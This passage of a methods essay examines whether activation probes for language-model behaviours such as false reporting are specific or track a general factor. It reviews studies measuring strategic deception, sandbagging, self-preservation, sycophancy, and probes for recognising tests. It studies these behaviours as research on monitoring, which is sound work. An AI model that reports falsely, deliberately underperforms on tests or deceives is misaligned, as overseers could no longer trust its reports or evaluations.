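| Sycophancy and instruction-breaking | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Probe and sycophancy | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Probe and instruction-breaking | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Probe and false reporting, predicted for a general probe | 0.61 to 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.34 |
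| Probe and false reporting, observed | 0.62 | 0.62 |

In the right-hand column, sycophancy and instruction-breaking are more closely related to each other than either is to false reporting. False reporting therefore has a loading of only about 0.70, and a general probe should predict it less well than this probe does.

Two controls make the test possible, but each prediction depends on a few noisy correlations. With a larger panel, the team can use all the controls together:

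1. Choose the control behaviours before seeing how well the probe predicts them, and measure their rates on the same models.
2. Fit a one-factor model to the behaviour rates, leaving out the probe, to estimate a loading λ for each behaviour.
3. Estimate the probe's correlation with the factor from the controls alone, as p = Σ(λₖ × r_Pₖ) / Σλₖ², where k runs over the controls.
4. Multiply p by the target's loading to get the correlation expected of a general probe, and subtract this from the observed correlation with the target.
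5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on bootstrap samples of the models to see how much the difference could vary.

The team can plot the probe's correlation with each behaviour against that behaviour's loading. A general probe's points should lie near a straight line through the origin, but a specific probe's point for the target should lie well above that line. The team leaves the target out of step 3 because a specific probe's high correlation with it would raise the estimate of p and shrink the gap between the target's point and the line.

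This method still works when sampling noise differs between behaviours, as long as the errors in their rates are unrelated. Noise lowers a behaviour's loading and its correlation with the probe by the same proportion, so a general probe's points stay on the line.

Twenty-four models are still very few. In the specific case above, a team would detect the difference only about two-thirds of the time, even if it could measure the general tendency perfectly. A team with only a handful of controls would measure that tendency imperfectly and detect the difference less often.

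The choice of controls may matter more than their number. Hwang and colleagues simulated medical studies that used negative controls to correct 95% confidence intervals for bias, and measured coverage, which is how often the corrected intervals contained the true effect. Five controls that shared the bias raised coverage in eight of ten scenarios, by between 1 and 60 percentage points. Using 30 of these controls instead of five added no more than 6 points. Controls that did not share the bias raised coverage in all four scenarios tested, but by at most 8 points. These simulations corrected estimates rather than testing probes, but adding irrelevant behaviours to a panel would probably help just as little.

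Bots and colleagues say it is unclear how to combine several negative controls, and warn that averaging results that point in different directions could hide a bias. They suggest ranking the controls in advance by how well they are likely to meet the assumptions. A factor model avoids averaging by predicting a different correlation for each control, but it assumes that one factor accounts for everything the behaviours share. A probe that detects dishonesty in general could predict false reporting better than the general factor does without being specific to false reporting. The panel should therefore include a few other dishonest behaviours, to check whether the probe also predicts those better than expected.

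### How much real behaviours have in common

Real models do seem to differ along something like G. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy and resistance to attack. It used 904 scenarios, many of which put the model under pressure over several turns. A language model judged each response from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better behaviour.

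The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54, close to the 0.50 in the invented example. Petrova and Burden then computed the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the 37 scores that captures the most variation between models. It accounted for 60.2% of the variance, compared with 7.8% for the second. In random data of the same size, the first component would exceed about 14% only one time in twenty.

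The table lists some of the loadings on this component. The last column shows the correlations expected from a hypothetical probe that tracks only the component and correlates with it at 0.66.

| Behaviour | Loading | Expected correlation with a general probe |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 0.963 | 0.64 |
| Sycophancy | 0.885 | 0.58 |
| Harmful content | 0.663 | 0.44 |
| Prefill attacks (the attacker writes the start of the model's reply) | 0.493 | 0.33 |
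| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) | 0.232 | 0.15 |
| Self-preservation | −0.113 | −0.07 |

A researcher who called this a deception probe and used prefill attacks as the control would find a gap of 0.31, larger than the invented team's gap. With sycophancy as the control, the gap would be only 0.06, so the same probe could appear selective or not depending on the control.

A low loading can also reflect a lack of variation. Sandbagging scores were close to the maximum for most models and averaged 4.83, which left little variation for any other behaviour or probe to predict. Privacy protection would be a more informative control, with scores ranging from 1.22 to 5.00 and a loading of 0.809. Near-duplicates are not always obvious from their names. For example, deception had a 0.936 correlation with boundary erosion, which means giving in to requests that gradually become more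 inappropriate.

The component's meaning is less certain than its size. Among the 19 models with a score on an index of general capability, the component correlated with that score at 0.72, so a probe that tracked the component might largely be detecting capability. Petrova and Burden also note that developers may train models on many of these behaviours together, and that 24 models are too few to establish the structure of 37 behaviours. They suggest that self-preservation may conflict with the other behaviours, but a correlation of −0.11 across 24 models could easily arise by chance.

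One language model judged all the behaviours, which may have made them look more alike. Models from two other developers mostly agreed with its scores on about 450 transcripts, but all three could share the same biases. To tell whether two behaviours are related or only their scores are, researchers need to measure each behaviour in more than one way.

### Several behaviours, several methods

Psychologists have a standard design for ruling out a general signal. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and listing all the correlations in one table. They argued that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, so two scores may correlate highly because they share a trait or because they share a method.

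They gave an example from 1934, in which researchers assessed schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty through ratings by other pupils and through a word-association test. Pupils' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The word-association measure of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with pupils' ratings of courtesy and 0.14 with their ratings of honesty. These low correlations suggest that pupils mostly gave the same classmates high ratings for everything, though someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

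Campbell and Fiske set out four requirements:

- Two methods of measuring the same trait should agree well enough to be worth pursuing.
- They should agree more closely than measurements that differ in both trait and method.
- They should also agree more closely than measurements of different traits by the same method.
- The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

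For probes, the traits are behaviours, and the two methods are reading activations and counting behaviours in sampled outputs. Suppose the invented team trains a second probe, for sycophancy, on the same other models as the first. It might find these correlations:

| | False-reporting rate | Sycophancy rate | Sycophancy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-reporting probe | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Sycophancy probe | 0.58 | 0.33 | – |

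The false-reporting probe predicts false reporting better than it predicts sycophancy. But so does the sycophancy probe, and the two probes' scores track each other more closely than either tracks any behaviour rate, so both probes are probably detecting much the same thing. Testing the fourth requirement would take at least three behaviours, because two behaviours have only one correlation between them, which leaves no pattern to compare.

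The second probe also makes it possible to compare two probes on the same behaviour. The correlations of 0.62 and 0.58 both use the false-reporting rates, so differences in how noisy or general the two behaviours are can't affect the comparison. If a sycophancy probe predicts false reporting almost as well as the false-reporting probe does, the original gap of 0.27 reflects differences between the behaviours more than it reflects the probe.

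Campbell and Fiske observed that psychological tests of the same trait by different methods typically agree no more closely than tests of different traits by the same method. They also described a test of social intelligence that lost credibility because its parts were less closely related to one another than to parts of a test of mental alertness. A behaviour probe could fail in the same way if it measured capability instead of the behaviour.

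### Prompt wording as a method

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how strongly the method used to build a probe can affect it. The probes were meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers build each one by taking the model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that look like ordinary use, which gives a direction in the activations.

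Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and kept the task text identical. Directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles). Directions built from different wordings averaged 0.37. Only 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, so most of what each direction captured was specific to its wording.

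The 400 prompts used to score these probes had a second problem. The prompts labelled as tests were multiple-choice questions, and the others were real user requests. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts told the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.993. As in Devbunova's study, a probe could score well by detecting the format.

Noël then checked how much of the published scores for four models a meaningless direction could reproduce. The original direction was the average of activation differences between paired versions of 204 questions. Noël randomly reversed the signs of these differences before averaging, which removed the distinction the direction was supposed to represent. Across the four models and two prompt formats, the scrambled directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, and they scored higher than the original in two of the eight cases. Their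 scores were high partly because the scoring method uses the best layer and ignores the direction's sign, which raises the score expected by chance.

These results don't show that the models fail to recognise tests, and Noël doesn't claim that they do. Three of the four models beat the scrambled directions by two standard deviations in one prompt format, but none did so in both. The word classifier's near-perfect score isn't directly comparable with the probes' scores, because only the classifier could learn from the labels of the prompts in the scoring set. However, these prompts can't separate recognition of a test from recognition of a format, so a researcher who uses such a probe to predict behaviour needs a control behaviour that also depends on format, such as how often the model answers with a single letter.

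### Using models trained for other behaviours

Researchers can also apply the same measure to models trained to behave differently, instead of measuring another behaviour in the same models. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 61 small models that they had trained to show one of three harmless quirks: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They wanted to find out how well various tools could detect a hidden quirk from activations.

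One tool, the logit lens, shows which words a model's activations make more likely. The researchers took the 100 highest-ranked words, had a judge pick out those relevant to the quirk, and added up their probabilities to get a score. But a judge looking for words about cakes may find a few in any model's list, and fine-tuning for any behaviour can change a model's activations. To see how high a score these causes could produce, they applied each quirk's judge to the models trained for the other two quirks.

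The result served as a noise floor. Many logit-lens scores fell below it, so the judge found no more relevant words in a model with the quirk than in models without it. The floor was close to zero for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A modest score from an oracle is therefore better evidence of a quirk than a modest score from the logit lens.

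The other models are good controls in that they went through similar fine-tuning but learned something else. However, some quirks are more alike than others. Cakes and Italian food probably share vocabulary, which could raise the floor for those two quirks, while submarines would share few words with either. The floor could therefore be too strict for one quirk and too lenient for another.

The invented team could adapt this design by training some models to be sycophantic and applying its false-reporting probe to them. If the probe's scores rose but the models did not report falsely more often, the probe would be responding to something other than false reporting. The team would have to measure both behaviours again after training, because training a model to misbehave in one way can make it misbehave in others.

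## What three studies found when they ran such checks

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make few grammatical mistakes if their activations clearly reveal the grammar of a sentence. The study covered 32 publicly downloadable models, ranging from 14 million to 8 billion parameters, with each model as one unit of analysis.

The predictor is the score of a linear probe trained on each model to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links every word to the word it depends on grammatically. The score is the share of links the probe gets right. The researchers used three kinds of probe. The structural probe predicts how far apart words are in the tree, the orthogonal probe is a more constrained version of it, and the head-word probe identifies the word each word depends on.

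The outcome is accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena. For example, one pair differs only in whether "donate" or "donates" follows "the guests who conceal every waiter". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

None of the three probes significantly predicted accuracy on the whole benchmark. The p-values were 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998, and the published figures imply correlations of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.00. The layer search can't have inflated these correlations, because the researchers chose layers by how well the probes did on separate text. With 67,000 pairs per model, sampling noise can't have hidden much of an effect either.

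Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing "does not at all predict" grammatical performance, but 32 models are too few to support so strong a claim. Even if the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the structural probe's correlation would run from about −0.07 to 0.57, which is evidence against a strong correlation but is consistent with a moderate one.

Comparisons within each model support the same conclusion. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of pairs, the researchers checked whether the structural probe recovered better trees for the sentences that a model judged correctly. Only eight sets showed a significant difference in at least five of the 32 models. Differences between models can't affect this result, since each model is compared only with itself.

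### Replacing the predictor instead of the outcome

The exception was anaphor agreement, which is whether a word such as "herself" matches the noun it refers to. The correlation with accuracy was 0.54 for the structural probe (p = 0.019) and 0.62 for the orthogonal probe (p = 0.002), with p-values corrected for testing 13 phenomena.

Some models may have better activations than others, which would help any probe and also improve grammatical accuracy. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a fourth probe on a task that needs no grammar. The probe estimates the distance between two words in GloVe, an older system that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. They used only pairs of words with the same part of speech, so that the probe couldn't succeed by telling nouns from verbs.

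This fourth probe is a control predictor, a different predictor tested against the same outcome. A control behaviour changes the outcome instead. The invented team's sycophancy probe was also a control predictor when it was used to predict false reporting. Its correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.62 for the false-reporting probe.

A control predictor tests whether almost any measure of the models would predict the outcome. If capable models rarely report falsely, for example, a probe for spelling ability might predict false reporting as well as the team's own probe does, and the team would have no reason to think its probe measures anything specific to false reporting. The team also needs a control behaviour to test whether its probe would predict almost any outcome. A probe that measures general misbehaviour very accurately could beat every control predictor on false reporting and still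 predict sycophancy just as well.

The correlations below, calculated from the published regressions, allow both comparisons. Irregular forms are words such as "broke" and "broken".

| Probe | Anaphor agreement | Irregular forms |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.54 | −0.06 |
| Orthogonal | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Control (GloVe distances) | 0.19 | 0.57 |

Agarwal and colleagues call the anaphor result probably spurious because a non-syntactic control probe can produce a similar fit, but that probe's similar fit was to irregular forms. It predicted almost nothing about anaphor agreement, and both syntax probes remained significant when the researchers added it to the regression (p = 0.040 and 0.005). The two similar fits, 0.54 and 0.57, differ in both predictor and outcome, so comparing them is neither a control-predictor test nor a control-behaviour test. The comparison does show that trying many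 combinations can turn up a surprising correlation.

The proper control-predictor test compares the entries within the anaphor column. Williams's test can also compare two predictors of one outcome, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives p-values of about 0.05 for the structural probe and 0.02 for the orthogonal one. Neither p-value is corrected for choosing anaphor agreement from 13 phenomena after seeing the results.

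In an earlier version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues suggested multiple testing as an explanation for the anaphor result. The published p-values are corrected for the 13 phenomena but not for the three kinds of probe. Tripling them to correct for both gives 0.006 for the orthogonal probe, which would remain significant, and 0.057 for the other probe. The two results are far from independent, though, because the probes' scores have a rank correlation of 0.87. In the published version, Agarwal and colleagues suggested saturation instead. The models' accuracies on anaphor agreement lie between about 93% and 100%, so a few weaker models could produce most of the correlation.

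The control predictor weakened the case for the head-word probe more on the full benchmark. The researchers trained a second copy of the control predictor on the layers they had chosen for the head-word probe. This copy's predictions had a statistically significant correlation of about 0.38 with overall accuracy (p = 0.031), compared with zero for the head-word probe.

The regressions treat all 32 models as unrelated, so they do not test whether model family or architecture explains the results. The sample includes five Llama models, four each from the GPT-2, Pythia and T5 families, and three broad architectures. The researchers also had to calculate sentence probabilities differently for some architectures, which could shift measured accuracy. Shuffling only within each architecture would show whether the anaphor correlation is more than a difference between architectures. For now, the study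 supports the narrow claim that how much of the dependency tree a probe recovers from a model is a poor guide to how many grammatical errors the model makes overall.

### Predicting one reader's brain activity

*Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* used both a label shuffle and a control outcome. Its data are EEG and eye-tracking recordings of 30 people reading sentences. The probes use a language model's activations for each word, compressed to 50 numbers, to predict the main outcome, which is the strength of fast (40 to 49.5 Hz) brain waves while the person looked at that word. On held-out sentences, probes fitted to individual readers had an average correlation of 0.183 with this signal, compared with 0.020 for one probe shared by all readers.

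When the researchers scrambled which signal went with which word, both figures fell to about 0.001. They ran only ten scrambles, so the lowest p-value the scrambles alone could give is 1/11, or about 0.09. But with roughly 5,000 words per reader, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.014. The true spread is wider because words in the same sentence are related, but even a spread four times as wide would not plausibly produce an average of 0.183 across 30 readers by chance.

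The scramble tests whether the probes predict anything, but the paper's main claim is that they capture something specific to each person. The paper tests that claim with a control outcome, the number of times a reader's eyes settled on each word. The table shows this measure and three others. The advantages were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Measure | Reader's own probe | Shared probe | Advantage |
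|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | 0.261 | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| Fast brain waves | 0.183 | 0.020 | 0.163 |
| Total reading time | 0.269 | 0.247 | 0.023 |
| Number of fixations | 0.234 | 0.231 | 0.004 |

Pupil size has the largest advantage, although it isn't a brain signal. Reading time, another eye measure, has a small but highly significant one (p = 0.00003). The researchers take the last row as confirmation that the advantage is specific to neural signals, but they could not have drawn this conclusion if they had used either eye measure as the control.

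Fixation count also fails one of the conditions for a fair control, because it probably doesn't share the main nuisance cause. Fitting each reader's noise, the paper's stated concern about separate probes, doesn't help on held-out sentences. A more serious problem is that the shared probe may be a weak baseline. EEG strength and pupil size can differ greatly between people in both average and spread. If the researchers pooled the raw measurements, readers with large swings would dominate the shared probe, and it might use some of its capacity to distinguish the two sets of sentences that different groups had read. Pooling would affect fixation counts much less, because they depend mainly on word length and frequency.

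One of the paper's checks suggests that this happened. The researchers regressed out word length, frequency, position in the sentence and predictability separately for each reader, which normally removes each reader's average too. Removing useful information should have made the shared probe worse, but its correlation with fast brain waves rose from 0.020 to 0.057, while the personal probes' correlation fell from 0.183 to 0.169. The personal probes' advantage shrank from 0.163 to 0.112, which is still highly significant. For pupil size, it shrank to 0.063.

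The researchers have not tested whether differences in spread between readers explain the rest of the EEG advantage. They could do so by giving every reader's measurements the same average and spread before pooling them.

The paper also applies one reader's pupil-size probe to another reader. Correlations ignore differences in average and spread, so a probe that fails on other people must have learned different weights. Personal probes' predictions correlated at 0.369 with their own reader's pupil size and at 0.143 with other readers'. The 0.369 may be inflated, since the same kind of probe reached only 0.261 on held-out sentences, but the gap is substantial either way. The same test on EEG would give better evidence for individual neural signatures than the fixation count does.

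The study also tested control predictors. Replacing the activations with GloVe's fixed word vectors lowered the personal probes' correlation with fast brain waves from 0.183 to 0.057, and replacing them with a random vector for each word lowered it to 0.010. The activations therefore carry information about these signals that the fixed vectors lack, probably including the effect of context. This holds whatever explains the personal probes' advantage, though a correlation of 0.183 accounts for only about 3% of the variance.

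### Reading the position or reading the state

Mehrafarin and Konstas designed their two controls to test whether their probes recognised only a token's position in the written reasoning. Each data point is the hidden state, or activations, at a single token. There are about 1.8 million for Llama and 2.2 million for Qwen, from 9,120 questions in 25 sets. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's led to a correct answer when inserted into the direct-answer run.

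A hypothetical case with two positions shows why it helps to run both a test that assigns each position a random label and one that shuffles the real labels within each position. Suppose insertions work 30% of the time at the first position and 10% at the second, and a probe distinguishes the positions perfectly but detects nothing else.

- On the real labels, it scores an AUROC of 0.66. Position helps, but most insertions fail at both positions.
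- If one position has the random label "success" and the other "failure", it scores 1.
- On labels shuffled within positions, it scores 0.66 again, because each position keeps its success rate.

If shuffled labels are the only control, a low control score could mean either that the probe can't recognise positions or that positions hardly matter. The random labels help distinguish between the two. The table gives the average selectivity against each control.

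| Control | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One random label per position | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

A probe that read only position would have a selectivity of about zero in the second row. All 50 probes were above zero there, although Qwen's probe for causal judgement had a selectivity of only 0.042. Position mattered most in Llama's multistep arithmetic, where the shuffled-label probe scored 0.699 and the real probe scored 0.879. The control probes used the penalty on large weights that suited the real probe instead of one tuned to their own labels, which may have inflated selectivity slightly.

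The probes also worked to some extent on sets of questions they had not been trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged only 0.518 and 0.507. Transfer was better between sets that needed the same type of reasoning, such as two logic tasks. Results that involve the same set are not independent, so Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this difference by shuffling the reasoning types among the 25 sets. None of 100,000 shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one in either model.

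These results rule out position as the main explanation, but they don't show that the probe distinguishes useful states from useless ones within a single chain of reasoning. Each question has only one state at a given position, so every comparison within a position is between different questions. A probe could succeed by detecting questions on which insertions tend to work, perhaps because those questions are easy.

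Differences between questions could account for much of the probes' selectivity. Suppose insertions worked for 32% of the states in half of the questions and 2% in the other half, which averages to 17%, the same as Llama's rate. A probe that recognised only which half a question belonged to would score 0.77 at every position. Its selectivity against the shuffled labels would be 0.27, close to the 0.284 that Llama's probes achieved. Keeping whole questions out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because a probe can still learn what easy questions look like.

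States from the same chain differ in their effects. When the researchers turned the last activation of the direct prompt towards the average of a question's successful states, Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. Turning it towards the average of the same question's failed states cut accuracy to 9%. But the researchers sorted the states by their known outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show that the probe can distinguish them.

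The data for a direct test already exist, because 96% of Llama's questions and 97% of Qwen's have both successful and failed states. The researchers could calculate AUROC separately for each question, which would remove any advantage the probe gets from recognising easy questions. They would still have to account for position, since earlier states succeed more often within a question too.
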